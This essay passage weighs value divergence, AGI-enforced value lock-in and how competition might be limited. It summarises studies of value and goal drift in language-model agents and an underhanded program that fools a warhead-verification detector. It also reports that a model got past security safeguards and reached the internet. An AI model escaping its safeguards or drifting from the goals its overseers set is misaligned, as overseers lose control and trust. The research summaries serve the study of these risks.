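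The best available survey evidence supports that last doubt. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions studied. The gap between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience.

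For example, in the survey's first round in each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest round, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan. Wealth alone doesn't explain such differences. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality rose much more in Canada.

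The overall trend is weaker than these examples suggest. Across all 40 questions, time had a small standardised effect (0.17) on the spread between countries, and most of the increase came in the earlier rounds of the survey. Values also converged within regions even as they diverged across the world. The link between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 to 0.35. On the same scale, wealth scored 0.59 in the last round.

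Some of the divergence could be temporary. *Cultures and Persons* describes Christian Welzel's finding that values favouring individual freedom rose in almost every country he studied, but fastest in the most advanced economies. If all countries are moving toward the same values at different speeds, the gaps between them will grow before they shrink. But this can't explain all of the divergence, because Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia on obedience. Welzel's work also complicates Hanson's explanation, because growing wealth and freer values each predicted the other across 49 countries.

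The surveys suggest that trade, travel and the internet won't bring everyone's values together by themselves, at least not within forty years. They don't refute Hanson's separate claim that elites now share a global culture, since a few thousand well-connected people can become more alike even as their countries' values diverge.

Attitudes can also change much faster than births and deaths would allow. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) studied 1.4 million visitors to research websites in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019. Visitors' self-reported bias fell by 18% for body weight and by 43% for sexuality, although their automatic reactions, which the sites also tested, changed less consistently. The visitors were volunteers, and different kinds of people may have come in different years. Even so, a change this large in a decade suggests that many people changed their minds. It doesn't show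 whether they did so because of good arguments or because everyone around them was changing too.

### What speed is worth

If regulation made values converge faster, it would bring the benefits of good values sooner, but could also leave less time to notice bad ones. Suppose that convergence takes 46 years under a regulator and 919 years under competition, and civilisation then keeps the winning values for the rest of a million years. Suppose too that nothing good happens until values have converged, which is the assumption most favourable to the regulator. If the values are good, the regulator then gains 873 good years, less than 0.1% of the total. If competition had a 50% chance of ending with good values, a regulator with a 49.95% chance would lose this whole gain.

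Speed matters more when there is a deadline. If one group is about to launch probes that nobody can recall, 919 years is too long to wait for everyone to agree that they shouldn't. A regulator could also be worth having if it chose better values than competition would. If competition leads to Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers, a regulator with even a modest chance of choosing well would be an improvement, whether it took 46 years or 4,600. Hanson guesses only how fast a regulator would act, not how well it would choose.

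Fast convergence also removes the minority that might have been right. Suppose any one group has a 1% chance of arriving at the correct moral view. If one group rules, the chance that anyone in power holds that view is also 1%. With a hundred groups that think independently, the chance that at least one holds it is 63%, and that group could try to trade for some of the distant galaxies. The real figure would be lower if the groups copied one another or all took advice from the same few AI systems.

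## Whether a central power could keep values fixed

A regulator that brought everyone to the same values in 46 years would still have to keep them there. People who hope that a central power will limit changes in values and people who fear that it will make bad values permanent both assume that it could do this. Nobody has managed it for long. The Catholic Church has lasted nearly two thousand years, but it once approved of burning heretics and now opposes the death penalty.

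In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values for millions of years, or even trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and someone would still have to choose to do this.

### How AGI could preserve a constitution

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill recaps their argument by imagining a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. The AGI might then run the country itself, or the power might build all its police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. The robots would also stop anyone from building disloyal robots.

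The power would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in several places, so that no single fire or bomb could destroy them all. Digital copying is exact, so repeated copying need not degrade the weights, and error-correcting codes can repair data that decays in storage.

The AGIs that did the daily work would have to keep learning, which would change their weights and perhaps their goals. So the central power would sometimes reload the original AGI to check whether the working AGIs still had the original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

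This regime would face no succession struggles, and it wouldn't need to watch its citizens if it designed them to approve of it. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can choose their children's values or live forever.

Outside shocks would also become rarer. Better forecasting would help with floods and plagues. No new invention could upset the balance of power at what MacAskill calls technological maturity, when people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always ends up in one slot.

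All of this assumes that the power can give the first AGI exactly the goal it wants. If training leaves the AGI with a slightly different goal, the backups will preserve that goal just as accurately, and the original AGI will approve successors that share it. Values could still become permanent, but they would not be the values anyone meant to keep.

### A million years of small risks

Even a very secure regime could fail if it had to last long enough. Suppose that one has a 1% chance of failing each century, whether through rebellion, war, a software fault or a gradual change in its values. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so its chance of lasting that long is

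0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which is practically zero. The regime would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, which is longer than people have been able to write.

For a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the risk *r* per century has to satisfy

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99

so *r* is about one in a million. That is very roughly the chance that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth in a given century. Every other danger to the regime, from coups to coding errors, would have to add up to no more than this.

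The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century, but a regime might become safer over time. MacAskill describes a government that can probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods cover a million years, so if each carries a 1% risk of failure, the regime has an 84% chance of lasting that long. If each carries a 10% risk, the chance falls to 17%.

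The regime would still need to become extraordinarily safe eventually. The seventeenth period lasts about 655,000 years, so a 1% risk over the whole period is about 1.5 in a million per century. But the regime wouldn't need to be that safe at first. It could start with ordinary surveillance and a loyal army, and use the time they gave it to develop better protection.

History gives little reason to expect that regimes become safer with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites research finding that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, which fits the calculation that assumes a constant risk. He also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as showing that states decay with time. But none of those states could copy its officials or restore its founder from a saved copy, so they may be weak evidence about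 a state that could.

We also don't know how large the risks would be, which matters as much as how they add up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a design has a hidden flaw that will ruin it within a few thousand years, and a 50% chance that it has no serious flaw. Its chance of lasting a million years is then close to 50%. So the fact that small risks add up over time doesn't show that every design will eventually fail, because some might have almost no risk.

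MacAskill doesn't claim lock-in is certain. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the future could be by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. He thinks leaders will at least try to entrench themselves, since so many have tried before. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 no Cathars were left in Europe.

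### Copies that vote

A regime could reduce some of these risks by asking several copies of its AGI the same question and following the majority. Engineers use a similar method for computers in spacecraft, where radiation can corrupt a machine's memory. Suppose that three copies answer a yes-or-no question, that each gets it wrong once in a thousand times, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

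3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million.

Voting cannot correct a fault that all the copies share. If the original misunderstood part of the constitution, every copy will misunderstand it in the same way, and they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Suppose one question in 10,000 touches on such a misunderstanding. The three copies will get about 103 questions in a million wrong, and adding another thousand copies could not bring the figure below 100.

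If several AGIs vote on a decision, their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision is right when the AGIs are more alike. The regime could build them separately so that they had fewer faults in common, but they might then interpret the constitution differently, and somebody would have to decide which interpretation was right.

Some questions might have no answer in the founders' values. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and a thousand emulations later merge into a single mind. It isn't obvious whether that mind should have one vote or a thousand. The regime could ask the original AGI, but someone would first have to tell it what had happened over the centuries. If one of the successors the AGI was supposed to check did this, a slanted account might get it to approve almost anything.

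Several successors could brief the original separately, and the regime could reset it afterwards so that nothing it heard changed it permanently. Separate briefings would expose one dishonest successor, but not a bias they all shared. The answers would also build up, as court rulings do. After ten thousand of them, the law might be unlike anything the founders imagined, even if each answer was faithful to the one before.

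### Why Hanson expects decay

Hanson gives examples of firms and software that don't age but still change or decay, and these examples count against stable values. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he adds that immortality isn't enough for a takeover either. He says people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly without one ruling the rest.

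*Will World Government Rot?* explains how software decays. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware and customers, usually haphazardly. Parts that were separate come to depend on each other, so each change takes more work than the last and people make fewer of them. A thorough reorganisation helps for a while, but eventually somebody nearly always throws the program away and writes a new one.

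Hanson thinks laws become tangled in much the same way. Justinian had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson isn't certain that a world government would rot too, and asks whether keeping it very simple, with few interdependent parts, might be enough to prevent this.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because software rots mainly when people change it or change what it has to work with. A video game from 1985 still plays exactly as it did then on a modern computer that emulates the old machine. A regime could leave its constitutional AGI unchanged and have it supervise a complete rewrite of all other software whenever that software became too tangled. At technological maturity, there would also be less new hardware to adapt to.

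But a regime can lose control even if its goals never change. For example, an AGI might keep its founders' exact goals but have to act through thousands of systems that nobody can safely alter. If a new disease appeared and those systems responded too slowly, the regime could collapse. A world government would have no rivals to force it to fix such problems, and Hanson notes that innovation falls sharply even in industries that a few firms dominate.

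If Hanson is right about decay, however, he has less reason to fear that a central power would fix values permanently. The danger would be a long period of bad rule followed by a collapse, with no outside society to help people recover. A regime that lasted 5,000 years could still wipe out every culture that disagreed with it. Decay would also be a problem for Bostrom, whose singleton would have to survive to keep selection under control.

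One of Hanson's readers suggested a world government that handled only planet-wide threats and human rights and left most other things to smaller bodies, which could take over each other's work if one failed. This might make the government last longer, but it would also leave most values free to change. A central power that wanted to control all values would have to give up some of this protection against decay.

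### Can a mind keep its values while it learns?

Hanson doubts that AGIs would have what he calls "value modularity", a separate part of the mind that holds values and that learning doesn't change. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* summarizes one of his talks, starting from ordinary decision theory, which divides each decision into values and beliefs about facts. If you take an umbrella because you hate getting wet and expect rain, a better forecast may change your mind about the umbrella without making you enjoy getting wet.

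People don't always keep their values separate from what they learn. A man might take up birdwatching to spend more time with his wife and, just by learning about birds, come to care about them for their own sake. Today's neural networks don't neatly separate knowledge from values either, because training can change both what a model knows and how it tends to behave by adjusting the same weights.

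A regime might avoid having to know which weights hold its constitutional AGI's values by storing the whole mind and never training it again. But the AGI would then have to rely on notes to run a changing world, like someone with amnesia who reads his diary every morning. If the notes were full of lies, it might act very differently even though its weights hadn't changed.

### How stable are the values of current AI systems?

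Experiments with language models can test small parts of this problem. A model's "values" here usually means a pattern in its answers or actions, and the tests are extremely short compared with a century. The models also have nothing like the backups and checks that a regime would use.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how models' stances on various topics changed in the later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with about three billion parameters (adjustable weights) on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, shifted its expected probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38. Most of the change happened very early. Models fine-tuned on Alpaca, another collection of examples, tended more towards supporting whatever they were asked about.

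The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. It changed the models' stances very little. Early training therefore had the most lasting effect, although the later stage may not have pushed the models very hard towards different stances.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to overturn what models had learned. Some models leaned towards typical Republican views, some towards typical Democratic views, and others towards neither. Researchers either trained them further on the majority answers of the opposing group or weakened the changes from the last stage of training, then counted how often their preferences flipped. A model's stability depended on whether its later training had changed its initial preference.

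Two models could therefore come to agree with a group equally often but in different ways, and one could be easier to change than the other. A regime that checked a successor only by asking what it valued would miss this difference. The regime would also have to test what the successor would value after more training.

Training a model for one purpose can weaken values that seem unrelated to it, even when nobody is trying to weaken them. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter base model to be compassionate towards animals. Training it afterwards to be helpful significantly weakened the compassion, while training it to write code did not. The compassion also carried over to every language they tested. These results come from one model and one set of training texts, so other models may behave differently.

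Values can also change much more in some models than in others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents a model's values as a direction and measures how far it turns when developers train the model to follow instructions. A turn of 90° means that the new direction has nothing in common with the old one. The angle was 89.4° for the Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and 82.8° for the one with three billion, but under 7° for earlier Llama models. The two Llama 3.2 models were also the smallest Llama models in the comparison, so the cause could be their size, their generation or something else.

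Long tasks can test whether an AI agent keeps its goal when it receives no further training. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how far agents strayed from the goal in their instructions when their surroundings offered competing goals. Some tests ran to more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long task while under pressure to pursue another goal.

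More recent models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Their task was to maximise profit for an imaginary hedge fund, and they usually kept to it even under pressure to do something else. But when researchers showed them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour instead of correcting it.

This is close to the problem of the man with the diary. The stronger models' weights had not changed, but the record was enough to make them drift. If a regime reloaded its original AGI and showed it centuries of decisions by successors that had drifted, the original might keep drifting the same way. A future AGI might be much better at noticing this, and a regime could train it to be suspicious of the systems that ran before it. The experiment shows only that keeping the weights fixed doesn't by itself keep behaviour fixed.

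Values could also drift when one model replaces another. Developers often train a new "student" model on the answers of an older "teacher", a process called distillation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests students' political preferences on topics that their training covered and on topics it left out. A regime would have to get through very many such handovers. If each generation kept 99% of its teacher's values and lost the rest at random, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 generations. Comparing every successor with the stored original, instead of its immediate teacher, could stop the losses from adding up.

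### Takeovers, distant colonies and aliens

Hanson also complains that MacAskill's book doesn't explain how a power with stable values would gain control of the world. He thinks only the "foom" scenario comes close, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it outstrips everyone else, and he considers this unlikely. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up progress enough. He thinks it fairly likely that one country or alliance would end up far ahead.

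Values could also become fixed without a takeover if separate countries or star systems each had an AGI enforce their own constitution. Two countries could also agree on a treaty that their AGIs enforced forever, though MacAskill says each side would have to verify that all the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty. Hanson's doubts about foom count much less against this kind of lock-in than against a single ruler.

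Keeping values fixed across a galaxy would be harder. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so sending a question from one edge to the other and getting a reply could take 200,000 years. Copies of an AGI that far apart could not usefully vote on anything urgent. Each colony would need its own AGI, backups and means of dealing with rebels.

MacAskill describes small spacecraft that would carry an AGI and tiny robots, then build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. He estimates that sending them to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond it, would take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. If they all left from one place, each could carry an exact copy of the same AGI, so the colonies would at least start with the same values.

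But a central power would have a great many chances to fail. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away per century, about 100,000 would break away every century. Even if the chance were one in a trillion, one system would break away about every thousand years.

How much this mattered would depend on whether attack or defence was easier. If defence were easier, a rebel colony could keep its own star but would struggle to take its neighbours' stars, so the regime would lose only a few systems. If attack were easier, loyal colonies would have a better chance of crushing a rebellion, but a successful rebel could also spread. A fault in the original AGI would be worse, because it might affect billions of colonies at once.

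Hanson expects even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations, which he calls "grabby aliens", in roughly a billion years. He concludes that nothing on Earth can make values literally permanent. But a regime with a one-in-a-million risk of failure per century would have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting the ten million centuries until the aliens arrived.

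## Whether competition can be limited without a dominant power

A central power could do enormous harm even if it collapsed after a few thousand years, so people who fear one would rather limit competition in some other way. Assadi describes three conditions that might prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government. The second is strong multilateral coordination, in which states or other groups restrain one another without a ruler. The third is a strong defensive advantage, which would make each group safe enough to ignore its rivals.

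Assadi thinks any one of these three might be enough, but he doesn't guarantee it. A world government, for example, could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to a future nobody wants, or it could fail to notice the danger. He claims only that without any of the three, it is hard to see how humanity could choose its future.

He thinks the evidence on whether a world government will emerge is mixed. Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, yet no state has ever ruled everyone. One country might manage it by growing much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. But wealth might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery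 make it very dangerous to invade.

### Restraint without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it unless a state runs it or enforces private ownership. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, showed that many communities had managed shared resources without either. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their fishing grounds into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and then moved over by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Cheating meant fishing in someone else's spot, which gave that person a strong reason to object.

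Countries sometimes limit competition without a dominant power too. They agreed to phase out CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer, although no world government could force them to. But the fishers had advantages that rival states often lack. They could see one another's boats, and none could have grown strong enough to seize the whole bay.

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why states often fail to agree. Fearon argued that rational leaders may go to war because they have private information about their own strength or because they cannot commit to keeping a promise.

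### Private information

War kills people and costs money on both sides, so they would do better to estimate each side's chance of winning and divide whatever they are fighting over accordingly. Suppose two countries both claim 100 oil fields, and a war would cost each of them the value of 10 fields. If both think the first country has a 60% chance of winning all the fields, it can expect 50 fields' worth from a war after subtracting its costs, and its rival can expect 30. Any split that gives the first country between 50 and 70 fields is better for both of them than fighting.

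Now suppose the first country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while the second, which has secret new weapons, thinks the first's chance is only 40%. The first won't accept fewer than 70 fields and the second won't accept fewer than 50, so no split can satisfy both.

They could settle this by showing each other their weapons, but doing so might weaken them. The United States, for example, might like to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, but the proof might reveal where its missiles are. Assadi hopes for verification methods that would reveal only what the other side needs to know. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about the paper, he borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. A bomb-sniffing dog can tell a guard whether a bag contains a bomb without anyone having to see what else is in it.

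Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, and they might let a country prove how many warheads it has. Trusted people could also help. Most countries let the Red Cross work on their territory during a war because they don't expect it to spy for the enemy.

### Promises that bind

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if the stronger one can demand more later. If the first country takes 60 oil fields, it will be richer next year and might demand another 20. Its rival may foresee this and prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. Companies mostly avoid this problem because courts enforce their contracts, but no court can force a nuclear power to keep an agreement.

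One remedy is for each country to deposit money with a neutral party and forfeit it for breaking the agreement. Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties. After the Iranian Revolution, the United States and Iran set up a joint commission to settle claims and paid them from Iranian assets frozen in American banks. Assadi sees this as a partial precedent and thinks the commission dealt with more than 90% of the claims.

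The deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch only half of violations, a country that could gain $10 billion by cheating would have to deposit at least $20 billion. That might work for carbon emissions, but hardly for a race to claim the nearest galaxies. A deposit also wouldn't deter a country that could conquer the world by cheating, because it would get the deposit back.

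Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Two powers that had agreed not to launch interstellar probes might station them at each other's launch sites, with orders to destroy any probe they found. Each power would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a trick in the software.

Assadi warns that this may be difficult, citing the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write C programs that look honest to an expert but secretly do something else. In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. A detector would compare each object with a genuine warhead and report only whether they matched, to keep the design secret. The winner, Linus Åkesson, wrote a short, simple-looking program that changed how many bytes of data the detector analysed. An object with very little fissile material could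 then pass as a warhead, so a country could dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons.

The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) sponsored the contest. In its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, an NTI vice president says such a program could let states "take credit for disarmament without actually disarming." The imaginary detector was the kind of limited verification that Assadi hopes for, so the contest casts doubt on his remedy for private information as well as on treaty bots.

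Some programming languages let developers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such proofs would make these tricks harder, but the two sides could still misunderstand what the specification allows.

Other writers expect AGIs to solve the problem by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so that they couldn't break a promise. Assadi doubts this because, if AGIs resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings hardly better than we understand our brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help honesty more than deception.

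Agents might not need a treaty if they could tell who was keeping the rules. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, everyone else does better by joining, so the code could spread everywhere without a government. It might forbid wasteful races, but it could also forbid heresy, and Hanson's worry about global mobs would apply to it. Bostrom would call the code a singleton if it coordinated the whole world.

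Growing wealth may make people readier to bargain. Suppose each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction, and they consider death no worse than bare subsistence. If they attack a neighbour, they have a 60% chance of killing the neighbour and doubling their wealth, and a 40% chance of dying. They would attack only if they owned less than about 2.8 times what they needed to survive, so a billionaire would not attack. This holds only for people who care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Growing wealth would not satisfy power-maximisers, who would also refuse many bargains that others would accept.

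In 2026, AI companies provided a small test of whether rivals can restrain themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour period on 12 September. That month, OpenAI paused much of its training and evaluation after one of its models got past security safeguards and reached the internet, and it said the pause hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, its rival Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI called for common standards the same day, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. In early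 December these measures were still short and voluntary, each company could end its own, and Anthropic's smaller research projects had continued. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a law can make everyone comply. He also wants independent assessors to work inside the companies, which would help with the problem of private information. UA.News notes that an agreement between the companies might count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The companies have shown that rivals can hold back briefly even when it puts them at a disadvantage, but at least one of them doesn't expect this to last unless a government enforces it.

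### Out of reach of rivals

Assadi's example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands, so the hunter-gatherers there could keep a way of life that farming had displaced elsewhere. Some of them still live that way.

Space may eventually offer similar isolation. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing could travel between them. A civilisation that still had its values by then could do as it liked with its own group. But that wait is several times the present age of the universe, and until then the civilisation would need some other protection.

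Assadi has no strong view on whether space favours defenders before that. They might see an attack coming from far away, but a fast projectile could come from any direction and wouldn't have to be very big to wreck a planet. The victims might not know who had launched it, so they couldn't deter an attack by threatening to strike back.

Even a perfect defence would protect only what people already had. The people most obsessed with claiming stars might still end up with most of them, unless others were as patient as Shulman's happier civilisation. Isolation also does nothing about competition inside each region, so each region would have to solve the same problem internally.

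### How likely is an unchosen future?

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they all fail. Assadi writes this as

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With an illustrative 0.7 for each factor, the result is about 34%. It falls below 1% only if each factor is near 0.2, so dismissing the danger requires about 80% confidence in each condition, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers in the paper, but on Hear This Idea he put his lower bound at roughly one tenth, equivalent to 0.46 for each factor.

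The true probability could be higher than the bound, since a world government might still let competition decide everything. It might also not last. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth has left.

The bound could also be too high, because it assumes that an evolutionary future is certain once all three conditions have failed. If Millidge is right that competition can produce cooperative values, it might happen to lead to a future most people would have chosen. A 50% chance of that would lower the 34% to 17%. Assadi also sets aside the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If the chance of that were 20%, the 34% would fall to 27%.

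The conditions also affect one another, so estimating each factor separately would be a mistake. If no world government forms because nobody can conquer anybody, defence is probably strong. If that lowers the last factor from 0.7 to 0.4, the bound falls to 20%. But if no world government forms because states hate one another, they will probably fail to make treaties too. If that raises the middle factor to 0.9 while the last stays at 0.7, the bound rises to 44%.

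People changed by competition might like the result, so Assadi asks what they would have chosen beforehand. He said in the interview that anyone who uses the formula should count only irreversible futures. Otherwise, a bad century followed by a recovery would count as much as a permanent loss.

### Reasons not to interfere

An evolutionary future would be an example of what Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, calls value erosion if it permanently and drastically reduced how good the future could be. But Assadi warns that trying to prevent value erosion may be hopeless. Many people fear it because leaders seem to have had little control over the course of history. If that's true, leaders who try to prevent value erosion will probably have little control either. This reasoning isn't decisive, because we can negotiate across the world in a way Stone Age people couldn't.

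Trying to prevent value erosion might also create other dangers, above all a global tyranny. Hanson worries that a world government would decay without rivals. But Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks stagnation might even help a totalitarian world government stay in power, because it is easier to avoid all change than to avoid only the changes that threaten the regime. Assadi thinks the Soviet system collapsed partly because its leaders could see that other countries were doing better, and a world government would have no other countries to compare itself with.

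He is more hopeful about helping states cooperate, because this would also reduce the risk of war. He doubts we can do much to create a defensive advantage, which depends mostly on what people happen to invent.

### When would a central power be worth the risk?

None of these writers says how likely a central power would have to be to turn out well before it was worth creating. A simple rule of thumb, meant only as an illustration, compares it with leaving competition alone. Let *G* be the value of good central rule, *B* the value of bad central rule and *C* the value of competition. If a central power turns out well with probability *p*, it is better on average than competition when

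*pG* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *C*, which means *p* > (*C* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*)

Suppose good central rule is worth 1, competition is worth 0.3, and bad central rule is worth 0, the same as an empty universe. Central rule then has a higher expected value than competition only if its chance of turning out well is above 30%. If bad rule would be worse than an empty universe, say −0.5 because of the suffering it would cause, the threshold rises to about 53%.

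Hanson and Bostrom would disagree about these inputs. Someone as hopeful about competition as Millidge might value it at 0.6, which raises the threshold to 73% if bad rule is worth −0.5. Someone who expected Bostrom's mindless outsourcers might value competition at 0, and would accept a central power with a 34% chance of turning out well.

The rule also leaves out treaties. Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance of achieving everything that good central rule would, and its failure would return us to competition. If good central rule is worth 1 and competition is worth 0.3, trying the treaty is worth 0.51 on average. If bad central rule is worth −0.5, a central power would need more than a 67% chance of turning out well to be a better choice than the treaty. A failed treaty could do harm, since an honest country could fall behind while its rivals cheated. Still, the possibility of a treaty is a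 strong reason not to start with a world government.

### Putting limits on the central power

A central power might be less dangerous if its founders could limit the harm it did when it went wrong. Suppose such limits raised the value of bad rule from −0.5 to −0.1 but also made good rule less effective, lowering its value from 1 to 0.9. The threshold would then fall from 53% to 40%.

The founders could give the central power very little to do, as Ord would prefer, but even a short law can require extensive powers to enforce. Inspectors could enforce a ban on interstellar probes by watching launch sites and the space around them. To enforce an equally short ban on creating power-maximisers, they might have to examine every new mind. The founders should therefore consider how much inspectors would need to see, as well as how many things the law forbids.

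They could also divide its powers. Suppose three separate bodies must all approve any use of force, and a would-be tyrant has a 10% chance of capturing each one. If the chances are independent, the tyrant has only a 0.1% chance of capturing all three, but a 27% chance of capturing at least one, which is enough to block action against a real threat. If any two bodies could authorise force, the tyrant would have a 2.8% chance of capturing at least two, which would be enough either to misuse force or to block it. The real risks would be higher if all three bodies relied on the same AI advisers.

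Divided powers may later become centralized. The United States began as a loose confederation, then adopted a constitution that created a stronger federal government. That government gained more power after the Civil War and in the 1930s. Assadi uses this history to show that a government can form largely by consent, but it also gives reason to doubt that a weak central body would remain weak.

An expiry date would force the central power to ask permission to continue. Suppose it needs its members' approval every thirty years, and a bad power has a 10% chance of losing each vote while a good one has a 2% chance. Over 300 years, the members would have a 65% chance of removing the bad power and an 18% chance of removing the good one. But a regime that controls the voters can renew itself. The law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament in 1933 was due to expire after four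 years. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and the Reichstag renewed the law.

A right of exit would restore some of the checks that Bostrom says a bad singleton would lack. When a single country is badly governed, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can inspire reform. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to preserve some of these checks.

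Moving between regions is fairly safe, because everyone remains subject to the same few bans. Leaving the central power's authority is much riskier, since the first to leave might be those who want to build power-maximisers. Leaving would be safest if defence were easy, because the leavers could then protect themselves without endangering anyone else. If attacking were easy, the central power would have a strong excuse to stop anyone from leaving. Whether American states could leave the union was unsettled until the Civil War established that they couldn't.

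All of these limits depend on the central power keeping its promises. If it had the only army, its promise to give up power after thirty years would be worth no more than a strong country's promise not to come back for more oil fields. The members would therefore need to keep some forces of their own.

For example, the central body might have 30% of the world's military strength and each of its ten members 7%. It would be more than four times as strong as any single member, so it could enforce a ban on any of them. But the members together would have 70%, so they could stop it if it tried to rule them. This would limit competition without a dominant power, as long as the members could agree on when to resist. If three of them sided with the central body, together they would have 51%.
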